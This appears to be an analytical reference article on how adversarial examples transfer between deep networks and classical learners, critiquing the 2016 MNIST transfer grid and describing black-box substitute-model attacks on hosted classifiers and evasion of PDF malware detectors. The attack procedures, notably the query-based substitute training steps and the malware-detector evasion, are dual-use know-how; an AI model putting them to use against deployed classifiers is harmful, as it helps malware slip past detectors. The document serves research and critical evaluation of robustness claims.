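# Transfer of adversarial examples between deep networks and classical learners

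## What a transfer rate measures and which learners are compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as scanned digits into 0 to 9. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images that deep neural networks mislabelled after changes almost too small to see. Many of these images also misled other networks, including ones with different layers and ones trained on a separate half of the data.

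An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one classifier and also fools another. Experimenters make the examples on a source model, which many papers call the surrogate, and test them on a target model. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that the target mislabels, though studies differ on what they count in that share.

An error shared by two networks may not be surprising, since they resemble each other in structure and training, but a network and a decision tree have little in common beyond the data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) named transfer between models from different learning methods "cross-technique transfer" and ran the first large comparison of it. If a change computed on a network also misleads the classical learners (logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and forests, and nearest-neighbour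 classifiers), one explanation is that all of these models rely on the same patterns in the data. Alternatively, the target may already have misclassified the input before the change, or the change may be so coarse that almost any classifier would fail on it.

### Perturbation budgets

The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change an attack may make to an input. In MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in many of the early experiments, each input is a 28 × 28 grey-scale image, stored as 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

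Raising every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a change of 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives a change of 1 in L-infinity, about 4.5 in L2 and 20 in L0. Because a change can be small in one norm and large in another, transfer rates measured under budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that L-infinity is common for images, while L0 may be better for data with yes-or-no features. For malware, they think the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its harm.

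### How the five learners assign labels

An attacker usually uses the input gradient to decide how to change an input. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label, and the input gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input coordinate increases.

For each class, logistic regression multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks the class with the highest. The input gradient exists everywhere and takes little compute.

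A linear support vector machine (SVM) also scores inputs by a weighted sum, but it is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. With more than two classes, a common scheme trains one SVM for each class against all the rest and picks the class with the highest score. The gradient of an SVM's score is its weight vector, and Papernot and colleagues attack SVMs by subtracting a multiple of that vector from the input. They list SVMs as non-differentiable, but this is true only of the final yes-or-no output. SVMs with a curved boundary, such as those with a radial-basis (RBF) kernel, also have smooth scores.

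A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to single coordinates of an input, such as whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label. A tiny change to the input doesn't affect the output unless it crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. The attack on trees in the same paper instead searches for a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the coordinates tested on the path to that leaf. A random forest combines the votes of many trees and has no useful gradient either.

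A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training data, finds the k stored points closest to a new input, and returns their most common label. Its output can change abruptly when the set of neighbours changes. To get a gradient, Papernot and colleagues replaced it with a smoothed version in which every training point votes with a weight that decreases exponentially with its squared distance from the input.

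A deep network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input. Networks and linear models are therefore convenient sources of adversarial examples, while trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers need either a special attack or a smooth substitute model.

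### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For an input x with correct label y and a loss L, it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Every coordinate moves by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard attack, takes many smaller steps of size α:

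xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

After each step, the projection Π moves any coordinate outside the budget around the original x back to the budget's edge. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss that FGSM treats as straight. For two-class logistic regression, the best direction is the same at every step, so FGSM already finds the most damaging change in the L-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

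A stronger attack on the source model does not always transfer better. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) generated adversarial examples on the image network ResNet-50 and tested them on another, VGG-16. FGSM gave error rates of 49.2% on the source and 54.6% on the target. A ten-step iterated version of FGSM, closely related to PGD, gave 99.6% on the source but only 36.5% on the target.

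A linear score is the easiest way to see why such small changes can work. Suppose the score has 784 weights, each of size 0.01 and of either sign, and ε = 0.1. FGSM moves each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction, which depends on the sign of its weight. Each pixel then shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and because all the shifts have the same sign, they add up to 0.784. If a coin toss chose the sign of each pixel's change instead, the shifts would mostly cancel. Their sum would have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, one twenty-eighth of the FGSM shift. In the general formula given by Goodfellow and colleagues, the score moves by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity size of the change stays the same.

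The same arithmetic applies to transfer between two linear models. Suppose the target also has 784 weights of size 0.01, and their signs match the source's at 448 pixels and differ at 336. The source's FGSM change then moves the target's score by 0.001 × (448 − 336) = 0.112. This is four standard deviations of the random change, even though the signs agree at only 57% of the pixels. Partial agreement is therefore enough for some transfer. Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients, generalises this agreement to other learners.

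### Ways of counting transfer

Papernot and colleagues' formula defines transfer as the number of inputs whose label from the target changes, but in their text they count the examples that the target mislabels. The two counts can differ when the target already mislabeled the original input. An input that keeps the same wrong label is included only in the second count, and one that moves from a wrong label to the right one is included only in the first. Wang, Ge and colleagues count wrong labels over all the adversarial examples, and complain that the field has no standard way of evaluating transfer.

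Other studies use different denominators. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe the "fooling rate" as the most popular measure. It is the target's error rate on examples that succeeded on the source. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target labelled correctly before they were altered. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, report the fall in the target's accuracy as a percentage of its clean accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, sometimes divide the target's error by its white-box error, which is its error on examples made with full knowledge of the target. This keeps a robust target from being mistaken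 for one that shares no weaknesses with the source.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. An experimenter makes adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, and 500 of them succeed on the source. The target labels 800 of the clean images correctly and 200 wrongly. After the images are perturbed, the target mislabels 240 of the 800. Of the other 200, 150 keep the same wrong label, 30 get a new wrong label and 20 become correct. The target therefore mislabels 420 adversarial examples, including 300 of the 500 that succeeded on the source. The target's white-box error is 84%.

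| What the study counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 80 − 58 | 22 points |
| Fall in accuracy, relative to clean accuracy | 22 / 80 | 27.5% |
| Changed labels | (240 + 30 + 20) / 1,000 | 29% |
| Wrong labels among images the target first got right | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Wrong labels among all images | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Wrong labels, divided by white-box error | 42 / 84 | 50% |
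| Wrong labels among images that misled the source | 300 / 500 | 60% |

All of these rates are valid, but they suit different questions. Someone worried about security may care about the 42%, since a wrong label does harm whatever caused it. As evidence that two learners share a weakness, the 42% is too high because it includes 150 images on which the change had no effect. The 60% may also overstate the shared weakness, because images that misled the source often lay close to a class boundary before they were changed, and such images may be easy to push across a boundary in any model.

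### Three checks on a transfer rate

A transfer rate is hard to interpret unless we also know the target's error on clean, unseen data, its error under random noise of the same size as the adversarial change, and whether a person would still give the changed input its original label.

Results from Szegedy and colleagues show why clean error matters. They made adversarial examples from MNIST training images on a small network and tested them on linear classifiers of the logistic-regression type. One classifier was inaccurate because it was trained with a very heavy penalty on large weights. It mislabelled 21.2% of the clean training images and 21.1% of the adversarial examples, so the adversarial examples did not increase its error. Another classifier, trained with a light penalty, showed real transfer, with its error rising from 6.7% on clean images to 28.9% on the adversarial examples.

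The clean error should also come from inputs outside the training set, because a learner that has memorised its training data has a misleadingly low error on it. Hsain and colleagues attacked their training images. Under FGSM, the accuracy of a three-neighbour classifier working on hand-designed edge features fell from 54.3% to 30.4%, a relative drop of 44%. In cross-validation, which tests a model on images held out of its training, the same kind of classifier reached only 26.9% on clean images. A clean training image is one of its own three nearest neighbours, and losing that advantage could account for the whole drop without any real transfer.

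Random noise is the other baseline. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the network's adversarial changes gave the lightly penalised linear classifier an error of 28.9%, while Gaussian noise of nearly twice their average size gave 5.0%. The damage therefore came from the direction of the changes rather than their size. Even a low transfer rate can exceed the noise baseline. They also tested one network's adversarial examples on a network trained on a separate half of the data, where the error was only 5.9%, but noise of about the same size gave 2.4%.

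Carlini and colleagues recommend trying 10,000 or more random changes for each input when testing defences, where a single success among thousands matters. A transfer rate is more fairly compared with the average error over random draws, since the transferred example gets only one try. This random-change control matters most when budgets are large. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, a common choice for colour images, a change may simply spoil the image for many models at once. Their main tests use 4/255 instead. They also run targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target gives one particular wrong label, a result that general damage to the image rarely produces.

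A large enough change can alter an input's true class, even when it stays within the budget. The usual definition assumes that this does not happen, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They built changes meant to turn one digit into another and asked people to label the results. Within an L-infinity budget of 0.3, people gave new labels to 21% of the images altered by an automated method and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. An FGSM change of the same size is not designed to change what people see and usually leaves the digit readable. Goodfellow and colleagues report that people read their images at ε = 0.25 without difficulty.

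*Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for SecML, a Python library for testing classifiers against attack, shows how this can completely invalidate a transfer result. The data are artificial points in a plane, in three round clusters centred at (−2, 0), (2, −2) and (2, 2), each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The code rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, then trains a linear SVM as the source on 1,000 points and six targets on 1,000 others: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest. Each target misclassifies 0.4% or 1.2% of the 250 clean test points. The attack then moves every test point towards the class centred at (2, 2), with an L2 budget of 0.4, and the mean error of the six targets rises to 65.87%. The tutorial takes this rise as a sign of how vulnerable learning models are to transferred attacks.

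The geometry suggests another explanation for the error that the tutorial reports, which is that the attack moves points into a different class. With clusters of this spread, each axis covers roughly nine of the original units, so a budget of 0.4 allows a move of about 3.6 units. The centre at (2, −2) is 4 units from the one at (2, 2), and the centre at (−2, 0) is about 4.5 units from it, so the midpoints are only 2 and 2.2 units away. A typical point therefore moves well past the midpoint and ends up among the points of the other class. Because the clusters are equally large and equally spread, the most probable class at any location is that of the nearest centre, so the new class is the best available prediction. The code counts this prediction as an error because it compares it with the old label. About two thirds of the points start outside the chosen class, which almost exactly matches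 the reported error.

A gradient-sign change has an advantage over random signs of a factor of √784 = 28 for an MNIST image, but only √2, or about 1.4, for a point with two coordinates. Small changes to two coordinates cannot add up to a large effect, so an attack on well-separated clusters in a plane has to move the point into another class's cluster. The six targets agree because each has correctly learned where the clusters are.

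## The 2016 MNIST grid of five learning methods

Papernot and colleagues used MNIST to test their hypothesis that adversarial examples transfer strongly both within a learning method and between methods. They trained several models of each kind to test transfer within a method. To test transfer between methods, they used a grid, trying the examples from every source on every target.

### Models and training data

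The five learners were a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. The network had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two layers of 100 units and a final layer with one output per digit. The SVM and the tree came from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

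For transfer within a method, Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained each learner on each set, which gave 25 models. For transfer between methods, they trained one model per learner on all 50,000 images. Source and target in the grid therefore had the same training data, whereas different models in the within-method experiment had no training images in common. Some of the transfer in the grid could come from quirks of the shared data.

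### Making examples on each learner

Papernot and colleagues used FGSM to attack the network and logistic regression. They describe the result for logistic regression as the most damaging change possible within the L-infinity budget, which is true for two classes but not always for ten. With ten classes, the gradient is the average of the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, minus the weight vector of the correct class. These probabilities shift as the image changes, so a single step can miss the most damaging change.

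For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they applied FGSM to the smoothed version with its distance-weighted votes. Let p be the correct class's share of the vote, c the weighted average of the training images in that class, and o the weighted average of the training images in all other classes. With the usual logarithmic loss, the input gradient works out as

2(1 − p)(o − c).

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it brightens the pixels where o is brighter than c and darkens those where o is darker. The weights fall so quickly with distance that a few close images dominate both averages. The attack therefore pushes a digit towards the closest images in other classes.

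The SVM attack was new and needs no optimisation. The SVM scores the correct class as w · x + b, where w is that class's weight vector and b is a constant. The attack computes

x′ = x − ε · w / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. This lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε‖w‖, and the label changes once some other class has the highest score. Here ε is the L2 length of the step, so its values are not comparable with those for FGSM. The step depends only on the correct class, which means that every 3 gets the same change, whatever its shape.

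The tree attack was also new, and according to Papernot and colleagues it was the first for decision trees. It starts at the leaf that the image reaches and goes up one level at a time, looking in the other branch at each level, until it finds a leaf with a different label. It then changes the pixels tested on the path between the two leaves so that the image ends up at the new one. It does not try to find the smallest change. The published pseudocode has a mistake. It alters the image only after a loop that is supposed to end when the altered image gets a new label, so a working version has to make the changes inside the loop.

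ART, a software library that includes this attack, illustrates it with a small tree on four features, F1 to F4. In the right half of the tree, an input with F1 of at least 3 gets the label C3 if F2 is 2 or less. If F2 is above 2, the label is C3 when F3 is below 1 and C1 otherwise. The input (4, 2, 0, 1) therefore gets the label C3, and the nearest leaf with a different label is C1. To reach that leaf, the attack raises F2 slightly above 2 and F3 to 1, and leaves F1 and F4 unchanged.

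The two experiments used different settings for these attacks:

| Source | Attack | ε within methods | ε between methods | Average L1 change between methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.25 | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | FGSM on the smoothed version | 0.3 | 0.25 | about 11.5% |
| Linear SVM | Step along the weight vector | 1.5 | 5 | 11.5% |
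| Decision tree | Search for a nearby leaf | none | none | 1.05% |

The L1 norm in the last column is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The percentages are probably averages per pixel, as a share of the range from black to white. FGSM would give 25% if every pixel moved by 0.25. But most of an MNIST image is black, and if the code kept pixel values between 0 and 1, about half of the changes would have no effect because a black pixel can't get darker. If the percentages are per-pixel averages, the total change is about 90 for most sources and about 8 for the tree.

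### Transfer within a method

For each of the 25 models, Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial examples from the test images and tried them on the other four models of the same kind. They tuned ε so that each model mislabelled nearly all of its own examples. Logistic regression models mislabelled more than 94% of the examples made on one another, and networks at least 49%. The gap between a model's error on its own examples and its error on the others' was wider for SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

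Similar weights explain the result for logistic regression. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that two logistic regression models trained to separate 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST have weights that look alike, so a change that harms one model also harms the other.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that SVMs resist because their training maximises the margin between classes, and that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers may resist because they are not differentiable. But the SVM perturbations were also much smaller. With ε = 1.5, their L2 length was at most 1.5. An FGSM change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has a length of 8.4, or about 5.9 if half of the pixels stay the same. The logistic regression perturbations were therefore roughly four to six times as long, and this may explain the difference without the wide margin. The tree perturbations were also tiny,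 so they could easily fail on another tree with slightly different thresholds. Size can't explain the nearest-neighbour result, because those perturbations had the same ε as the ones for networks and logistic regression.

### Transfer between methods

Papernot and colleagues call transfer between methods "a strong but heterogeneous phenomenon", and the grid shows large differences between targets. Of the examples made on logistic regression, the SVM mislabelled 91.43% and the tree 87.42%. Across all sources, they report that the tree had the highest error of any target, ranging from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the network had the lowest, from 0.82% to 38.27%. They also describe the nearest-neighbour classifier as resilient.

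The lowest of these rates, 0.82%, probably reflects no transfer at all, since a convolutional network usually mislabels about 1% of clean MNIST digits. The source was most likely the tree, because its changes to the images were so small.

A sixth target was an ensemble that output the most common label among the five models' votes. Its highest error was 44.14%, on the examples made on logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the vulnerability of each voter, but voting also gave considerable protection. The error rates of the SVM and the tree on these examples add up to 178.85%, so both must have been wrong on at least 78.85% of them. The ensemble was wrong on only 44.14%, so on at least 34.71% of the examples it was right when both of those models were wrong.

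Logistic regression was probably also wrong on nearly all of these examples, since they were made using it, so only the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier were left to vote for the correct digit. Those two votes would lose if the other three models all chose the same wrong digit, so in many of these cases the three must have given different wrong labels. A high transfer rate between two learners therefore does not mean that they make the same mistake.

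### The network's error on its own examples

The upper end of the network's range, 38.27%, is probably its white-box error and not a rate of transfer from another method. When Papernot and colleagues choose substitute models for their later attacks on hosted classifiers, they write that logistic regression has higher transfer rates than the deep neural network (DNN) "except when targeting DNNs themselves". The grid contains only one network, so the exception must be the network's error on its own examples, which they seem to count as transfer. If their range for the network includes this error, then 38.27% is the white-box error unless examples made on the SVM, the tree or the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled the network more often than its own did, which would be surprising.

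On this reading, FGSM failed on 61.73% of the images even though the attacker had full knowledge of the network. That could reflect a weak attack more than a robust network. In the ResNet-50 test by Wang and colleagues, using ten attack steps instead of one roughly doubled the error on the source model.

If the network's white-box error is 38.27%, every rate of transfer from another method to the network is below that figure, and the network resists other methods' examples even better than the published range suggests. These rates should also be compared with 38.27% rather than with the higher rates elsewhere in the grid. For example, a source that misled the network 10% of the time would look negligible next to the 91.43% for logistic regression and the SVM, but that is about a quarter of the error rate FGSM achieved with full knowledge of the network.

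The comparison of sources would also be affected. The rates for examples made on the network include the 61.73% that did not fool the network itself. Logistic regression might be the better source simply because FGSM works so well on it. A stronger attack on the network might narrow the gap, though stronger attacks do not always transfer better.

The two experiments also differ in how robust the networks appear. Networks trained on 10,000 images mislabelled at least 49% of the examples made on other networks. If the white-box reading is right, the network trained on 50,000 images mislabelled only 38.27% of the examples made on itself. Either the larger training set or the smaller ε (0.25 instead of 0.3) could explain the difference.

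The top of the tree's range is 89.29%. If that range includes the tree's own examples, the leaf search failed to produce an error on at least 10.71% of the images, even though it is designed to continue until the label changes. One possible reason is that the search replaces whatever label the tree first gave, so when that label was wrong, the new one may be right.

### Unequal changes and the missing noise test

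The tree's examples cannot be compared fairly with the others, because their average change was only about one eleventh as large. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust the tree attack to match. Low transfer from the tree to other learners may therefore mean only that the changes were too small. A fairer test would extend each change in the same direction until it was as large as those for the other learners, or compare how large a change each pair of models needs. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) argues more generally that an attack's success rate is not a sound measure of transfer by itself, and that evaluations should account for the amount of distortion.

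The other changes were large. In a table of distances between MNIST digits, Goodfellow gives an L1 distance of 19.9 between the closest 7 and 9, and an L2 distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9. The changes in the grid had an L1 size of about 90, if the percentages are averages per pixel. An FGSM change this large can still leave the digit readable, because it moves no pixel by more than 0.25, which is too little to fully draw or erase a stroke. The SVM attack has no limit per pixel, and its L2 step of 5 is longer than the distance between that 4 and 9. The step follows the SVM's weights, not a path toward a real digit, so it probably doesn't turn one digit into another. But Papernot and colleagues report no test of whether people could still read the results.

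They also give no error rates for random changes of the same size. Goodfellow (2017) writes in the lecture slides *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* that "Adversarial examples are not noise" and shows a random change with an L2 length of 3.96 that leaves a digit's class intact. He adds that experiments typically use a length of 7, which is what FGSM produces when it moves all 784 pixels by 0.25. A classifier may still misclassify an image that a person can read, so this example does not replace a noise test on each target.

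The missing test with random noise matters more for some targets than for others. Changing each pixel in a random direction usually barely moves the score of a linear model with this many inputs, so noise is very unlikely to explain why the SVM mislabelled 91.43% of the examples from logistic regression. This result is the grid's best evidence of a shared weakness, although both models are linear and were trained on the same images.

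The tree differs because it compares single pixels with thresholds, so a large change in either direction can flip a comparison. Suppose an image goes through 12 comparisons and random noise has a 10% chance of flipping each one. The chance that at least one flips is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Not every flip changes the label, but noise alone might account for much of the tree's error. Without a measurement of the tree's error under random noise, even the 87.42% for examples from logistic regression is weak evidence that the two learners rely on the same patterns.

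Papernot and colleagues also don't report the clean error of the models in the grid, though they list the accuracy of the 25 smaller models. The logistic regression model that Amazon's service trained on MNIST for the same study mislabelled 7.83% of clean test digits, which is a rough baseline for a linear model. Subtracting an error of that size would have little effect on a transfer rate of 91.43%, but it could remove much of a low one.

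### Whether a missing gradient protects a model

The grid does not support a general rule that non-differentiable classifiers resist transfer. Papernot and colleagues suggest non-differentiability as the reason trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resist adversarial examples made on other models of the same type. But in the grid, the tree was the most vulnerable target and the nearest-neighbour classifier was among the most resilient, although neither has a useful gradient. The network and logistic regression differed just as sharply, although both have gradients.

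A missing gradient makes it harder to create adversarial examples on a model, but it doesn't stop examples made on other models. Goodfellow calls the same problem in network defences "gradient masking". These defences hide the useful gradient from an attacker without making the decision boundary any safer, so they appear to work against direct attacks but fail against examples made on other models. An ordinary decision tree has the same weakness, although its lack of a gradient was never intended as a defence.

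Attackers can also work without a gradient, so lacking one is not enough to protect a model. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, note that most efficient attacks do not apply to random forests and similar models, whose outputs change in steps. They search instead for a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that produces a wrong label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, likewise found that tree-based models are vulnerable, and proposed training trees against the worst input change of limited size.

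The resistance of the nearest-neighbour classifier therefore needs another explanation, which probably has to do with how it uses distances between whole images.

### Later accounts and similar experiments

Later accounts disagree about which learners were resilient in the grid. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), names networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, as Papernot and colleagues do. Another, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), mentions only networks. Topcuoglu and Lunsford's university course notes, *CY 7790, Lecture 6* (2021), credit nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees with some resilience because they are non-linear. For trees, this fits the experiment on transfer within methods but contradicts the grid. The notes also call logistic regression the only linear model in the study, but the SVM that Papernot and colleagues trained was linear too,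 although they list SVMs as non-linear. It was highly vulnerable to examples from logistic regression.

Goodfellow, one of the study's three researchers, later summarised it by saying that adversarial examples often transfer between entirely different algorithms, "such as SVMs and Decision Trees". The grid supports this for transfer to the decision tree, which mislabelled at least 47.20% of the examples from each source. It did not fairly test transfer from the tree, because the examples made on the tree had much smaller perturbations.

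Topcuoglu and Lunsford point out that MNIST is a relatively easy dataset and call for the same measurements on others. Similar experiments, such as the SecML tutorial and the tests by Hsain and colleagues, used different data, learners or both, so they do not directly check the 2016 numbers. A direct check would repeat the grid on MNIST with a multi-step attack on the network, tree examples with perturbations enlarged to match the rest, and random noise of the same size for every target.

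## Substitute models against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google

The experimenters had full access to every source model in the MNIST grid. Someone attacking a classifier on a company's servers can usually only send it inputs and read the labels it returns. Transfer offers a way around this limit. The attacker trains a substitute model on those labels, makes adversarial examples on the substitute, and sends them to the target.

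### Early attacks on PDF malware detectors

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors were linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and small neural networks, each trained on 500 files, and they took counts of about 100 keywords as input. The attack could add up to 50 keywords to a file but not remove any, since removing embedded objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Each surrogate was the same type of model as its target and was trained on only 100 files, labelled by the target.

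An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM almost always succeeded after adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attacks made on surrogates that used the same learning method as the target succeeded only slightly less often. Training the surrogates on the target's labels was not essential here, because the targets classified almost all files correctly and the true labels gave similar results.

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tested transfer between methods by attacking PDFrate, an online service that scored each file by the percentage of trees in a 1,000-tree random forest that voted "malicious". They had descriptions of 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could change 68. Since a forest has no useful gradient, they computed the attack on an RBF SVM. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, also recommends a surrogate with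 a smoother objective function.

The attackers started with 100 malicious files, 97 of which had a score of 100%. After the attack, the median score was 29% if the SVM had learned from PDFrate's own training files, and 34% if it had learned from files the attackers collected themselves. The second SVM was almost as useful as the first, even though it classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

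Šrndić and Laskov expected surrogates to work because models depend on "general statistical properties which are shared among many learning methods", an early version of the idea that different learners rely on the same patterns. But their experiment is weak evidence for this idea, because the attack also pulled each file's features towards those of known benign files. Any competent detector might give a low score to a file with mostly benign features. A simpler attack copied the features of benign files without using a gradient and reduced the median score to between 28% and 42%, depending on what the attacker knew. Imitating benign files may therefore explain much of the original attack's success, even if the SVM and the forest share no specific weakness.

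### Training a substitute from the target's labels

The PDF attacks needed a collection of real files. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, found a way to start with far fewer real inputs and generate the rest:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as 10 images of each digit, and query the target for their labels.
2. Train a substitute on the labelled images.
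3. For each image x in the set, create a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)). Here y is the label that the target gave x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1.
4. Query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set, and train the substitute again from scratch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

They also tried querying the target with Gaussian noise, but the substitutes didn't learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

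Each round doubles the set, so a seed set of n images requires n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400.

In their later transfer study, Papernot and colleagues added two refinements. The first, the periodic step, reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. This may help partly because a negative step moves an image towards a class boundary, where the target's output is more informative, while a positive step moves it to where the substitute is more confident of the label. The second, reservoir sampling, limits the number of new images. After three normal rounds, each further round adds only 400 images, derived from a random selection of the existing ones, so six rounds take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

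### The first hosted target

The first target of this method was a network trained on 50,000 MNIST images by MetaMind, a hosted deep-learning service. Its accuracy on held-out images was 94.97%. Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first substitute had an accuracy of 81.20% on MNIST test digits and the second 67.00%. They give a query count of 6,400, which fits the 100 drawn digits, since starting from 150 images would take 9,600.

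They then made FGSM examples on each substitute with ε = 0.3. The MetaMind network mislabelled 84.24% of those from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. As with PDFrate, the second substitute was nearly as effective as the first despite being much less accurate.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues conclude from a similar test on traffic signs that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability". But across the nine substitute networks they compared on MNIST, accuracy and transfer rate had a correlation of 0.88. Much of this correlation comes from the three networks without convolutional layers, which had both the lowest accuracy (69% to 71%) and the lowest transfer rates (43% to 54%). Architecture may therefore have affected both accuracy and transfer rate, without accuracy itself making the examples transfer.

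### How closely substitutes matched their targets

In the transfer study, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for each of the five learners in the grid. They measured the match rate, which is the share of MNIST test images that the substitute and the target label the same way. These are the match rates after nine rounds, in percent:

| Substitute | Network target | Logistic regression target | SVM target | Tree target | Nearest-neighbour target |
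|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Network, periodic step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, periodic step and reservoir sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic regression, periodic step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, periodic step and reservoir sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

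The highest rates required many queries. Nine doublings of 100 images take 51,200 queries, more than the 50,000 images used to train the targets. With reservoir sampling, nine rounds take only 3,200 queries.

A high match rate doesn't prove that the substitute has copied the target's boundaries. If a target labels 92% of the test digits correctly, a perfect classifier matches it on 92% of them without querying it. The match rate also covers only unaltered digits, while an attack depends on how the two models classify altered ones.

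Papernot, Jha and colleagues got more direct evidence about those responses by comparing the gradient signs of their substitute networks with those of a target network. The signs agreed more often than they would by chance, especially at pixels in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Agreement grew over the rounds of training, and substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels where the signs usually agreed.

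Linear SVM substitutes matched 79.80% of an SVM target's labels but only 11.98% of a network's and 11.97% of a logistic regression model's, close to the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten digits. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the way SVMs learn their boundaries may explain these results.

That explanation seems incomplete. All three targets presumably gave nearly the same labels to the 100 clean seed digits, and an SVM trained on those alone should do much better than chance. The failure therefore probably came from the images added later or from an error in the procedure. Papernot and colleagues call for tests with other ways of adding images. Until someone runs them, the 12% figures are poor evidence that an SVM can't imitate the other learners.

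### A tree that is hard to imitate but easy to fool

The decision tree was the hardest target to imitate. The best network substitute matched 62.75% of its labels, and the best logistic regression substitute matched 41.93%. Yet the tree was also the most easily fooled target in the grid. It mislabelled 87.42% of the examples made on a logistic regression model that had never seen the tree's labels, so a model can evidently fool the tree without learning to predict its labels.

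Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree is hard to imitate because it is not differentiable. But the nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either, and a network matched 85.67% of its labels.

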